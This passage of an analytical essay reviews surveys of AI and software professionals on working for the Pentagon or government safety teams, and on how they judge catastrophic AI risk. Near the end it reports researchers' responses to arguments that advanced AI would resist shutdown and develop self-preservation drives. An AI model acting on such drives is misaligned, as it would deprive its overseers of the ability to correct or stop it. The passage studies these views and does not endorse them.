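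In its later comparison with RAND's survey, CSET gave a lower response rate of 1.4 per cent, from 164 responses, and dated the survey to 2019. That rate would imply about 11,700 invitations, nearly three times the original number. The 2019 date may come from the two focus groups the researchers held that November and December to refine their questions. The original report is the better source because it describes each wave of invitations and explains how the researchers calculated the rate. Either rate leaves ample room for non-response bias, so the difference matters little in practice.

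The researchers tested whether the military subject was discouraging people from responding. In one pilot, they removed the words "defense" and "security" from the invitation's description of the survey. The response rate was slightly higher than with the original invitation and slightly lower than with an invitation to a shorter questionnaire, but all three rates were between 3 and 4 per cent. They cautiously concluded that people in this industry may not answer surveys much, whatever the subject.

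This is weak reassurance. Each pilot round went to 300 people, so a response rate of 3 per cent meant 9 replies and 4 per cent meant 12. The test also didn't measure who replied. If the neutral invitation had attracted three more pacifists and three fewer enthusiasts, the results would have changed without affecting the response rate.

Respondents matched the people invited quite well on location and size of employer. But 71 per cent said they were very interested in government and politics, and 35 per cent had given money to a political campaign in the past year, compared with 22 per cent of Americans in a 2018 survey. Aiken and colleagues attribute this to the industry's high education and income. People with political opinions may also have been more likely to reply.

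### Positive, neutral and negative

Of the 140 people who answered the main question, 38 per cent felt positive about working on a DOD-funded AI project, 39 per cent were neutral and 24 per cent felt negative. Strong feelings were rare, and CSET reported in a separate commentary that only 7 per cent felt extremely negative.

These results contradict the idea of an industry united against the Pentagon, provided the respondents were fairly typical. They don't show that most AI professionals would agree to work for the Pentagon. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley should fight its stigma against military work* cited the study as finding that 78 per cent saw Pentagon work as positive or neutral, which adds the neutral respondents, the largest group, to the side the writer favours. Adding them to the negative side instead would show that 62 per cent were not positive. A neutral answer might mean that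 the respondent would take the right project, had never thought about it or didn't expect to be asked.

Many respondents may rarely have had to choose whether to work on a DOD-funded project, since only 17 per cent said they always knew who funded their projects. Respondents with a negative view of DOD work rated the importance of the funding source at 4.4 on average, compared with 3.5 among those with a positive view.

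Even fewer people answered the later questions, because 28 per cent of respondents took only a short version of the survey and others stopped partway. Most findings on motives and trust come from 60 to 80 people.

### Reasons to accept and reasons to refuse

Aiken and colleagues asked about motives in two ways and got different answers. When respondents gave the most convincing reason for DOD work in their own words, about 65 per cent mentioned doing good, most often for the country. One wrote of "helping protect my country and its citizens". Forty per cent mentioned research opportunities or funding. When respondents chose from a list, the most common choice was interesting problems, followed by access to unusual resources such as data and computing power. Just under half chose civic duty.

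Press coverage reflected the benefits respondents chose from a list. In Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020), Catherine Aiken said the biggest draw was cutting-edge research on complex problems, with patriotism a motive for some. This understates how many people thought first of doing good. But the list did not include scientific progress or useful research as ways of doing good, so respondents who cared about those may have ticked "interesting problems" instead. The researchers also suggest that people think first of doing good, then find other benefits more compelling when reminded of them. The survey does not settle whether recruiters should appeal first to patriotism or to interest in the research.

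An appeal to serve the country may persuade some people whom an appeal to serve the armed forces would not. Half of the respondents who were positive about DOD work chose advancing the DOD's mission as a benefit, and none of the negative respondents did. Civic duty was the only benefit on which the two groups did not differ significantly. But only 17 negative respondents answered this question, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference on civic duty.

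The most common reason for refusing was concern about causing harm, which 59 per cent of respondents described in their own words. Their examples included killing, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Some objected only to combat or offensive uses. The next most common reason was limits on the research itself, such as being unable to publish or losing control of a project's direction. Only two people mentioned the administration then in office.

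Respondents who disliked the idea of working for the DOD overwhelmingly chose one drawback, discomfort with how it might use their work. Those who liked the idea more often chose security clearances and under-resourced projects, which only 6 per cent of those who disliked it (one person in 17) selected. Faster clearances would therefore remove an obstacle for people who already want to help but do almost nothing for those who object to what the department does.

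### Familiarity and trust

Respondents who knew more about the DOD, or had worked for an employer with DOD-funded projects, were more positive about DOD-funded work. Those who had worked on such projects themselves were the most positive. CSET suggested that the department could win people over by explaining itself better, for instance by stressing that it mostly funds systems that help people make decisions rather than replace them.

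That advice assumes that familiarity changes minds. It might, but people who dislike defence work also avoid jobs that would make them familiar with it, and some respondents said that concerns about the DOD had influenced where they worked. Aiken told FedScoop that the link was significant but not causal. The study also found that the 63 per cent of respondents whose companies had held a DOD contract since 2015, according to federal contracting records, had views no different from those of the rest. The difference appeared only among people who themselves reported experience with defence work, and they may have sought it out or at least noticed it.

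More than three-quarters of respondents trusted their own employer to develop AI in the public interest, and about as many trusted academia. Only a minority trusted the US government, the US military or American technology companies. More respondents trusted the European Union and intergovernmental organisations than any of those three. In a 2018 survey of the American public, by contrast, the military ranked second, just behind university researchers. An appeal that relies on trust in the military should therefore work less well with AI professionals than with the general public.

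Respondents' low trust in the government to develop AI did not reflect a general hostility to government. Thirty-one per cent trusted the federal government to do what is right most or all of the time, compared with 17 per cent of Americans in a 2019 poll. Among agencies, respondents rated the National Science Foundation and NIST most favourably and the Department of Homeland Security least favourably. Those who were positive about DOD work and those who were negative about it differed significantly in their views of DARPA, the Navy, the National Security Agency and Homeland Security, but not of NIST or the National Science Foundation.

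This is probably the survey's most encouraging result for frontier safety recruitment, because NIST is the parent agency of CAISI. Someone who would refuse to work for the Pentagon might not object to working for NIST. But the evidence is thin. Each respondent rated either NIST or the National Science Foundation, so only about 33 people rated NIST, five years before CAISI existed. Someone who admired a standards agency in 2020 might feel differently about a testing centre that reportedly answers to a White House office.

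### The foreign-threat question

Aiken and colleagues listed nine factors and asked respondents which would increase their willingness to work on a DOD grant or contract. One factor was an increased threat to the United States from foreign adversaries. It was selected by 40 per cent of the 53 respondents who were positive about DOD work, compared with 9 per cent (three people) of the 33 who were negative.

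The gap is probably not due to chance alone. The 95 per cent ranges for these two percentages, calculated from the group sizes, are about 28 to 53 per cent for the positive group and 3 to 24 per cent for the negative one. Taken at face value, the results suggest that a growing threat would mostly increase willingness among people who are already willing.

The most popular factor in both groups was the ability to provide a global benefit, such as humanitarian relief. A majority of all respondents said they would be more willing if the money were only for basic research. Just over 40 per cent chose each of three other factors: defensive applications, a stronger DOD commitment to safety and security, and a stronger DOD commitment on privacy and bias. The foreign threat was among the least popular factors, along with fewer publication restrictions and collaboration with US allies. Among negative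 respondents, 45 per cent said administrative or non-combat work would make them more willing, five times as many as chose the foreign threat.

The researchers asked separately about the ethical principles for AI that the DOD had adopted in February 2020. The survey included a link to the principles, which two-thirds of respondents had not heard of. Over half said the principles made no difference to their willingness, and almost all the rest said they were more willing because of them. Those who were more willing would have less reason to be so today. The department's AI strategy of January 2026 treats "responsible AI" and ethical considerations as "blockers" to remove (Defense One, 2026), under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". It also requires contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use".

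For the foreign-threat item, CSET's respondents had to imagine a more dangerous world, guess how willing they would be in it, and compare that with how willing they were already. Their answers are predictions about themselves, so the item doesn't test whether the national-security framing persuades people. Testing that would take a vignette experiment in which only some respondents read an argument about the threat, and CSET's respondents read none.

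*Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) showed how bad people are at this kind of comparison. In one test, Americans read that a Democratic colleague had accused Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican politician from Minnesota, of sexual harassment. Asked directly, 87 per cent of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support him, while 57 per cent of Republicans said it made no difference. The researchers then showed the accusation to some of another group of randomly chosen respondents and asked the whole group to rate their support for Cornish on a seven-point scale. The accusation had almost no effect on Democrats' ratings but lowered Republicans' ratings by about two points, the reverse of what people had reported.

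The likely explanation is that respondents answer questions about change by stating their existing views. Democrats who said the accusation made them less likely to vote for Cornish mostly meant that they would not vote for him. In 12 of 20 comparisons with experiments, direct questions about change gave the wrong direction for the effect. A later *Errata* note corrected four errors in the paper but did not change that count.

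An engineer who already likes defence work might likewise tick "increased threat" to say that defending the country matters, and an opponent might leave the box empty to show dislike of the Pentagon. If so, the gap between 40 and 9 per cent would partly reflect the difference in attitude that CSET used to divide the groups. CSET seems to have asked about general attitude first, which should help, though Graham and Coppock found that this order reduced the problem without removing it. Their evidence comes from the general public and mostly concerns politicians and policies, so it is a reason to doubt CSET's figures but can't be used to estimate their error. The threat argument could be more or less persuasive than the figures suggest.

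The wording causes two further problems. Respondents could select only factors that would increase their willingness, so those who would be put off by talk of foreign adversaries could not say so. The question was also about an actual increase in the threat, whereas a recruiter can only claim that the threat is serious, and the researcher may not believe it. Many officials would say that the threat from China has grown since 2020, but the survey recorded only how respondents expected to react to such a change. Finding out whether they were right would require surveying the same people again.

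### The experiment

The experiment avoids the problem of self-reported change, because each respondent judged only one project. Aiken and colleagues asked people to imagine that their employer was considering a bid for a DOD contract, and randomly assigned them one of five descriptions:

- Machine learning to predict extreme weather, as part of US disaster relief (21 respondents).
- The same weather prediction, as part of global disaster relief with US allies (26).
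- Machine learning to make soldiers more effective through augmented-reality headsets, as part of US combat efforts (19).
- The same headsets, as part of work with US allies on global security (27).
- Machine learning to improve the DOD's back-office operations (25).

Respondents then rated their willingness to work on the project. The share who were very or somewhat willing was 86 per cent for US disaster relief, 81 per cent for global disaster relief and 42 per cent for the US battlefield project. It was 64 per cent across all five groups, so the global battlefield and back-office groups must have averaged about 55 per cent.

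The groups were tiny, so the percentages are less precise than they look. Eighteen of the 21 people in the US disaster-relief group were willing, and 8 of the 19 in the US battlefield group. For groups this small, the Wilson interval gives a more reliable 95 per cent range than the usual margin of error. With a proportion *p*, a group of *n* people and *z* = 1.96, it is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

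For disaster relief, *p* is 0.857 and *n* is 21, which gives 0.80 ± 0.15, or about 65 to 95 per cent. For the battlefield, *p* is 0.421 and *n* is 19, which gives about 23 to 64 per cent. The two ranges do not quite overlap. Newcombe's method, a standard way of combining them, puts the gap between the two projects at about 14 to 65 percentage points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these respondents preferred disaster relief, but it gives only a rough idea of how strongly.

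It is less clear why respondents preferred disaster relief. The projects differed in technical problem as well as purpose, and some machine-learning engineers may find weather prediction more interesting than headsets. Respondents were also significantly less willing to do back-office work than disaster relief, although neither would directly hurt anyone. This suggests that avoiding harm was not the only reason for their preference. They may have wanted to do good, or they may have found office software dull. Frontier safety work also tries to protect the public from harm, so it could share the appeal of disaster relief, but the experiment did not include it.

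Whether a project was American or global made no significant difference. This is weak evidence that the national-security and civilisational framings work equally well, because the "global" versions described the DOD working with American allies, which still concerns one side's security. The samples were also too small to rule out a sizeable effect. For disaster relief alone, the data fit anything from an 18-point advantage for the global version to a 26-point advantage for the American one. Combining the relief and battlefield groups still leaves a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way.

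The result helps to explain why "global benefit" was so popular among the nine factors. That option gave humanitarian relief as its example, so respondents who ticked it could have been choosing the relief or the global reach. The experiment tested the two separately, and only the relief made a clear difference. Aiken and colleagues draw the same conclusion. The popularity of global benefit is therefore weak support for a civilisational appeal.

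The researchers also asked what people would do if their employer bid for the contract they had read about. Across all five versions, 36 per cent said they would express interest in joining the project, 24 per cent would do nothing and 20 per cent would avoid working on it. Avoidance was the most common response to the battlefield projects. Very few would resign, or publicly protest or speak out against the bid, so most of the unwillingness would not have been visible to an employer as protest.

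These answers were about contracts at the respondents' current companies, so even the most willing respondents were not agreeing to change jobs, which recruits to a government safety team would have to do.

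## Surveys on military uses of AI: software engineers and machine-learning authors

CSET mostly asked about Pentagon work in general, though in a small experiment each respondent judged one project. Two larger surveys asked about particular military uses of AI. RAND surveyed American software engineers in 2020 and 2021, and a group of academics surveyed authors of machine-learning papers around the world in autumn 2019. Opinion varied so much between uses that someone's general attitude to "military AI" is a poor guide to what they will accept.

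### A survey the Pentagon paid for

Under pressure from its engineers, Google had recently given up the Department of Defense's (DOD) Project Maven and stopped bidding for a large DOD cloud-computing contract. DOD officials cited both decisions in *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies*, a request for the White House budget office to approve a survey. They complained that most commentary on engineers' opinions relied on preconceptions or anecdotes. Two DOD offices hired RAND to conduct the survey, at an estimated cost of $650,000.

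RAND's *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* (2022) presents survey findings on staff at three large technology companies, alumni of top-ranked computer-science departments, and software engineers at defence contractors. Edwards (2022) reports in *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley* that 1,178 people replied between December 2020 and April 2021.

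RAND had hoped for more responses than it got. In a recruitment plan with the same title as the finished report, *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*, James Ryseff aimed to recruit 500 people each from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, plus separate samples of students, aerospace engineers and the general public. The DOD's request allowed for 4,000 survey responses, over three times as many as RAND got. The response rate was about 1.1 per cent, so RAND must have sent more than 100,000 invitations.

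Some of the nonresponse may have little to do with engineers' views, because RAND planned to buy contact details from companies such as LinkedIn, and bought lists contain dead addresses. But the plan also gave wary engineers reasons to stop: the invitation would explain the study's purpose, respondents would not be paid, and a federal privacy notice would appear just before the first question. If these deterred people who distrust the DOD more than they deterred others, RAND's totals overstate engineers' comfort with military AI.

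### Where engineers drew the line

RAND described ways the armed forces might use AI and asked respondents how comfortable they were with each. The scenarios differed in their distance from the battlefield, the destructiveness of the action and the degree of human oversight, according to RAND's summary, which UNDEF, an Argentine defence university, reprinted in *La inteligencia artificial (IA) es clave para el ejército de EEUU*. An office program that checks invoices would be at one extreme on all three, and a weapon that picks its own targets at the front and fires without human approval would be at the other.

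CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* quotes RAND's description of respondents as "overwhelmingly comfortable" with protective and non-battlefield uses. These included auditing financial transactions and helping in natural disasters, but also optimising battlefield supply chains and using force to intercept unmanned weapons. Supply chains deliver ammunition as well as food, so engineers who accept the last two uses have not ruled out helping to fight a war.

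Respondents objected most to uses in which AI would take part in killing people. Many had serious concerns even about AI that recommends lethal force and leaves the decision to a human. Seventy-one per cent were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. CSET describes respondents as "uniformly uncomfortable" with this use, which is too strong if the other 29 per cent did not express discomfort.

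At the three technology companies, about a third of respondents were uncomfortable with lethal uses. This is much lower than 71 per cent, presumably because it also covers cases in which a person makes the decision. RAND concluded that there did not appear to be an "unbridgeable divide" between Silicon Valley and the DOD, which seems fair for most of the uses it tested. But a project that depends on a few hundred particular researchers, as Aschenbrenner's would, cannot easily replace a reluctant third of them, whereas a company that sells logistics software to the army can assign the work to someone else.

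Silicon Valley engineers' distance from the armed forces does not seem to have made their attitudes very unusual. Fewer than 2 per cent had served in the military, compared with almost 20 per cent of engineers at defence contractors, but Edwards reports that attitudes across the three populations were more alike than different.

### What machine-learning authors opposed

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed people whose work is closer to frontier safety research. They wrote to 3,030 researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, the two leading machine-learning conferences, and offered one in ten respondents a $250 gift card. Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, 524 of them (17 per cent) completed at least part of the survey.

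Each respondent considered two of three applications, chosen at random: lethal autonomous weapons (defined as systems that can target and fire on their own once a human has activated them); surveillance technology for intelligence agencies; and logistics algorithms for the military. Respondents rated their support for researchers working on each application in the country where they themselves did research, so someone in Germany judged work for the German armed forces. Those who opposed an application then chose from a list of actions they might take if their organisation took it up. The lower half of the table gives those choices as a share of everyone who considered the application.

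| | Lethal autonomous weapons | Surveillance | Logistics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strongly or somewhat oppose | 74% | 41% | 14% |
| Neither support nor oppose | 14% | 26% | 36% |
| Strongly or somewhat support | 7% | 28% | 44% |
| Would avoid the project | 55% | 29% | 10% |
| Would sign a petition | 45% | 25% | 7% |
| Would speak out publicly | 25% | 14% | 3% |
| Would resign or threaten to | 31% | 11% | 2% |

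The 74 per cent who opposed work on autonomous weapons is close to the 71 per cent in RAND's survey who were uncomfortable with unsupervised lethal force. The surveys reached different people and asked different questions, so their agreement makes the finding more believable than either result would be alone.

The surveys appear to differ more on logistics. The engineers RAND surveyed were overwhelmingly comfortable with it, but fewer than half of the conference authors supported it. Some of the gap probably comes from the wording of the questions, because people with no strong view can say they are comfortable with something without supporting it.

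Zhang and colleagues also compared respondents with a random sample of 446 non-respondents. Respondents were more likely to work in academia (80 per cent, compared with 68 per cent of non-respondents) and had been cited less. The larger share of academics makes little difference to the results on autonomous weapons, which academics and industry researchers opposed almost equally, averaging −1.31 and −1.29 on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). Industry researchers were more opposed to surveillance work than academics were (−0.54 compared with −0.19), so a sample with fewer academics might have shown more opposition to it. These comparisons don't show whether non-respondents felt differently about the military.

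### Avoiding, protesting and resigning

The share of a laboratory's researchers who would actually resign over autonomous weapons is probably lower than 31 per cent, a level that would deter managers from proposing the work. The survey offered "resign or threaten to resign" as a single option, and someone who threatens to leave may stay after winning a compromise. Most respondents were also academics, many of whom could safely assume that their university would never build such a weapon. In CSET's survey very few people said they would resign, but they were asked about projects such as weather forecasting and headsets for soldiers, not weapons that fire on their own.

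Avoiding a project is more likely than resigning to affect recruitment, and willingness to do it varied little with the seriousness of the application. Among opponents of autonomous weapons, 75 per cent said they would avoid the project, as did 74 per cent of opponents of surveillance and 72 per cent of opponents of logistics, although the last group contained only 40 people. Across the same three groups, the share willing to resign or threaten to resign fell from 42 per cent to 27 and then 18. A researcher can decline an offer over a mild objection, and the recruiter may never learn of it.

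The totals in the table may understate avoidance because only opponents saw the follow-up question. The totals therefore leave out any researcher who neither supported nor opposed logistics work but did not intend to do any.

Fifty-nine per cent of respondents supported Google's decision to let its Maven contract lapse, and 9 per cent opposed it. The question referred to ethical concerns raised by some employees but included no argument for the project, which may have made respondents more likely to support the decision.

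People who opposed autonomous weapons more strongly also tended to be more supportive of Google's withdrawal from Maven, even though Maven analysed footage and did not fire weapons. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated support for the withdrawal, on the same scale from −2 to 2, at about 0.4 for someone neutral about autonomous weapons and 1.3 for someone strongly opposed to them. A safety team that tests models for the armed forces could meet similar objections from people who oppose autonomous weapons.

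### Whom they trusted

Researchers based in the United States had little trust in their country's military to shape advanced AI in the public interest. On a scale from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal), they gave it 0.73, compared with 1.56 from the American public in a 2018 survey. They trusted the Chinese military even less, at 0.30. They gave 1.11 to the US government, 1.59 to OpenAI, 1.91 to the European Union and 1.96 to an intergovernmental research organisation like CERN, the European physics laboratory. Each of the researchers' averages comes from about 50 or 60 people, but the gap between the US military and the international bodies is far too large to be due to chance.

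These scores suggest that a civilian agency would have an easier time persuading researchers than the DOD, and that an international project would have an easier time than either. They are less useful for choosing between the national-security and civilisational framings, because respondents rated organisations, not arguments, and an American agency could use either framing. Zhang and colleagues also note that the most trusted bodies had only a small part in developing or managing AI, so they had had few chances to lose respondents' trust.

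In 2019, then, an OpenAI researcher who moved to the US government would have been joining an organisation that their peers trusted less than OpenAI. That may have changed, since OpenAI is now a much larger and more commercial company. The software engineers RAND surveyed in early 2021 trusted the chief executives of technology companies almost as little as elected officials and the heads of federal agencies, so low trust in the federal government doesn't imply loyalty to an employer.

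### Seeing a threat and refusing the project

In all three populations RAND surveyed, more than 75 per cent of respondents regarded China and Russia as serious threats to the United States, and more than 66 per cent rated cyberattacks a critical threat. Nearly 90 per cent thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies against foreign aggression.

At least 75 per cent of respondents saw China and Russia as serious threats, and 71 per cent were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force without supervision, so at least 46 per cent (75 + 71 − 100) must have held both views. By the same calculation, at least about 60 per cent both approved of force in defence of the country or its allies and were uncomfortable with an AI that kills without supervision.

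These views are consistent, because an engineer can fear China and still think that a particular weapon would make matters worse. For example, an autonomous system that misreads a radar signal could start the war it was meant to deter. RAND's question about force also specified a defensive war, which contracts rarely do. An engineer willing to help defend Estonia can't control where the government uses the software next, and that is a substantial objection for respondents with so little trust in officials.

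Believing that a job needs doing also doesn't oblige anyone to do it. Most people who think their country needs an army don't enlist. Some of the engineers RAND surveyed may also have felt they were already doing their part, since people who keep Chinese hackers out of a large cloud provider are defending the country even though they don't work for the Pentagon.

Of 13 problems for companies and governments to manage, the conference authors rated "reducing risks from US-China competition over AI" the least important, at 1.77 out of 3, while the American public gave it 2.52. The low score does not necessarily mean that they were less worried about China. Respondents who feared an arms race should have rated the item highly, but those who wanted America to win the competition might have seen no reason to reduce it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their wording affected the result. Nearly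 half of the respondents also worked outside North America and had no particular reason to see the rivalry as theirs. The score does not contradict RAND's finding, but it is a reason not to assume that talk of a race will move an international group of researchers.

Cyberattacks seem a better subject than China for recruiting engineers to safety teams. Testing whether a model can break into a computer network is defensive, nonlethal work on a threat that most of the surveyed engineers already took seriously. RAND recommended that the DOD explore more collaboration with Silicon Valley on cyberattacks. The survey didn't measure whether engineers would leave their jobs to do this work.

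The conference authors cared about safety too, and 68 per cent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority, under a broad definition that included making a system's behaviour match its operator's true intentions. Their views on openness suggest that secrecy could put them off. Eighty-four per cent thought that researchers must share a high-level description of their methods every time, but only 22 per cent thought the same about the trained model. A team could therefore satisfy most of them by publishing its methods while keeping dangerous models to itself, but a fully classified project could not. Most also accepted some restraint in principle, as 59 per cent agreed that institutions should discuss the ethics of publishing potentially harmful work beforehand.

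### Comfort is not an offer to help

RAND describes its report as a study of engineers' views and their willingness to contribute to the DOD's AI projects. CSET concludes that both surveys found most technology professionals "comfortable and willing to work on DOD projects", but RAND's respondents rated only their comfort. Zhang and colleagues asked whether other researchers should do the work, then asked about protest and refusal. Respondents who supported research on military logistics had no opportunity to say whether they would like to work on it themselves.

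For weapons engineers, comfort is probably a rough upper limit on willingness, since few would volunteer for work that makes them uneasy. For safety researchers, discomfort could instead increase willingness. Alarm at AI that recommends targets might lead someone to join a testing team, to find the errors before the armed forces rely on it. That person would appear among the uncomfortable in RAND's data, and a recruiter who went by comfort alone would rule them out.

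RAND's scenarios are also hard to apply today because each stated what the AI would do and how closely people would supervise it. A company that supplies a general-purpose model to the DOD cannot give its staff that assurance, because the department could use the same model to plan deliveries and to help choose targets. Under the contracts the department demands, which allow "any lawful use", engineers would lack the information on which RAND's respondents based their answers. An engineer who was comfortable with most of the scenarios in 2021 might reasonably refuse a contract that covers all of them.

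### The 2026 dispute and the questions left over

In early 2026, during a public dispute over who sets the limits on military AI, the Pentagon barred the use of Anthropic's model because the company would not allow it for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Conference authors surveyed in 2019 had most opposed roughly the same two uses, although the surveillance question concerned intelligence agencies in general and did not specify spying on a country's own citizens.

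Pollsters asked the public about the dispute. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a Morning Consult survey of 1,976 adults for ITIF, a technology-policy think tank. In the survey, 67 per cent thought technology companies had a duty to limit how their products are used, whether or not the government agreed, and 53 per cent thought a company should be entitled to rule out particular uses of its AI, such as autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The advocacy group ARI (2026) had the same firm poll another 2,200 adults in March.

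A national sample of about 2,000 people contains hardly any AI researchers, so neither poll measures what researchers think. Researchers may support company limits even more strongly than the public does, since the American public in 2018 trusted the military about twice as much as US-based researchers did in 2019. That is a guess, and it assumes that the gap has lasted. The RAND and conference surveys predate the release of ChatGPT, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the dispute with Anthropic, each of which could have changed opinions, and not necessarily in the same direction.

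CSET has announced more recent survey work. To be useful for a national project, a new survey would have to ask questions that RAND, CSET, and Zhang and colleagues did not. It would need to ask whether respondents would leave their jobs for a government safety team, given a stated salary and stated rules on publishing, and whether they would stay if the government took control of their employer. It would also need to ask whether they would test a model for dangerous behaviour if the armed forces could use the results to deploy it sooner.

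A vignette experiment could also describe the same safety post to everyone, but name the DOD as the employer for some respondents and NIST for others. If 40 per cent would be interested in the DOD post and 50 per cent in the NIST post, researchers would need about 390 responses to each version for a standard 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At RAND's response rate, that would take roughly 70,000 invitations, probably many times the number of people who do frontier safety work anywhere. At the rate Zhang and colleagues achieved, it would take about 4,500.

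## How researchers respond to arguments about catastrophic risk

Both framings work only on researchers who already believe that AI is dangerous or can be persuaded that it is. Surveys suggest that many researchers take the risk to humanity seriously, but few name it as their main worry, and hardly any name rivalry between countries.

### How much danger researchers see

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the latest round, published in September 2026, it emailed 19,874 addresses in December 2024, received 2,052 replies (10 per cent) and analysed 1,580 of them, according to a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median respondent put the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. That wording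 comes from the 2023 round, as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In 2023 the median was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, according to Grace, Stewart and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

Opinion shifted less than the doubling of the median suggests. People tend to give round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent when only a few of them change their minds. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a figure of at least 10 per cent, so the median only just reached 10.

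A team at University College London (UCL) asked a different question and got what looks like the opposite answer. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to take a survey in June and July 2024, and analysed responses from 4,260 of them (4.3 per cent). The response rate they report, 7.6 per cent, counts everyone who started the survey. The team asked respondents to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI. Of the 3,718 who answered, only 3.4 per cent named existential risk, meaning an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction. Malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9 per cent) and misinformation (8.8 per cent) were each more common answers.

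O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology. They also criticise AI Impacts for treating respondents as forecasters, which they say hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the method because they misunderstand it.

The two results are compatible. Someone can think there is a one-in-ten chance of disaster, perhaps decades away, and still worry more about misinformation at the next election. AI Impacts raised the subject of extinction and asked for a number, which may have made it seem more pressing, while the UCL question did not capture most people's second-greatest worry. UCL also counted alignment and control (4.0 per cent), advanced AI (2.0 per cent) and disempowerment (1.0 per cent) separately from existential risk. Because some answers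 fell into several categories, the four together cover at most about 10 per cent of respondents.

Only 0.2 per cent named geopolitics, which is fewer than ten people. Respondents were also much less enthusiastic about government funding for military AI than for health care and education. An appeal based on a race with China would therefore rely on a worry that few of them put first. Malicious use is a more promising basis, as cyberattacks were with the software engineers RAND surveyed. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that 272 experts in a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study most often put weapons and cyberattacks among their top three concerns, though that panel included policy advisers as well as researchers. But worry about misuse doesn't always favour the government. One UCL respondent worried about how "bad actors, armed forces and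 profit-hungry corporations" use AI.

A small minority might still be enough if they have the right skills, because Aschenbrenner's project needs a few hundred people. The UCL team identified 165,226 authors, and if its respondents were typical of them, 3.4 per cent would be about 5,600 people.

Doubts about the pace of progress could weaken both appeals. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for a report published in 2025, and 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, according to O'Donovan and colleagues. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4 per cent of them thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, while 22.3 per cent thought it already existed.

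Almost two-thirds of the Cybernews respondents found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The poll is too small to establish a trend, but it is the only one of these surveys conducted after the public warnings of human extinction that Chivers (2026) described in September in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

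### Why researchers disagree

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. The invitation did not mention AI safety, so people's views about it did not influence whether they replied. Gates presented two arguments: that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, which is dangerous, and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut down. Fifty-five people accepted the first argument at some point in the conversation, and 55 accepted the second.

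Objections to the first argument were mostly about engineering. Some interviewees expected developers to solve the problem in the normal course of their work, or to catch faults in testing before release. Others replied that people have alignment problems too, or that alignment does not have to be perfect. The usual objections to the second argument were that nobody would give an AI an objective that led it to resist shutdown, and that humans or other AI systems would be monitoring it. Seventeen people said that misuse was the bigger problem.

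A researcher who expects testing to catch the faults is making a prediction, so a well-documented case in which testing failed should do more to change their mind than another thought experiment. In early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, there were few such cases to cite.

Severin Field surveyed people with machine-learning experience about these objections in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 of Gates's interviews, then wrote nine statements and asked respondents how far they agreed with each. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written conference papers, and 111 took part. The seven statements that bear most directly on risk are below.

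| Statement, in shortened form | Agree |
|---|---:|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
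| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% |

At least 20 per cent (77 + 43 − 100) must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people generally overstate them. Someone could hold both views if they take accidents seriously but find talk of extinction overblown. A dramatic appeal might therefore irritate many of the 77 per cent who agreed that researchers should be concerned.

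Many respondents did not know the technical arguments. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. The term describes the tendency of AI systems with very different goals to seek the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21 per cent knew the idea well or fairly well. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives this figure as the share who had heard of it at all. Forty-seven per cent knew the alignment problem well or fairly well.

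Respondents who knew more about these ideas tended to be more worried. Field infers that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, so explaining the concepts might reduce it. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and some respondents were safety researchers. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that risks are overstated was also weak, at −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in agreement. About four in ten of Gates's interviewees never accepted the first argument, even after it was explained to them.

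### What persuades them

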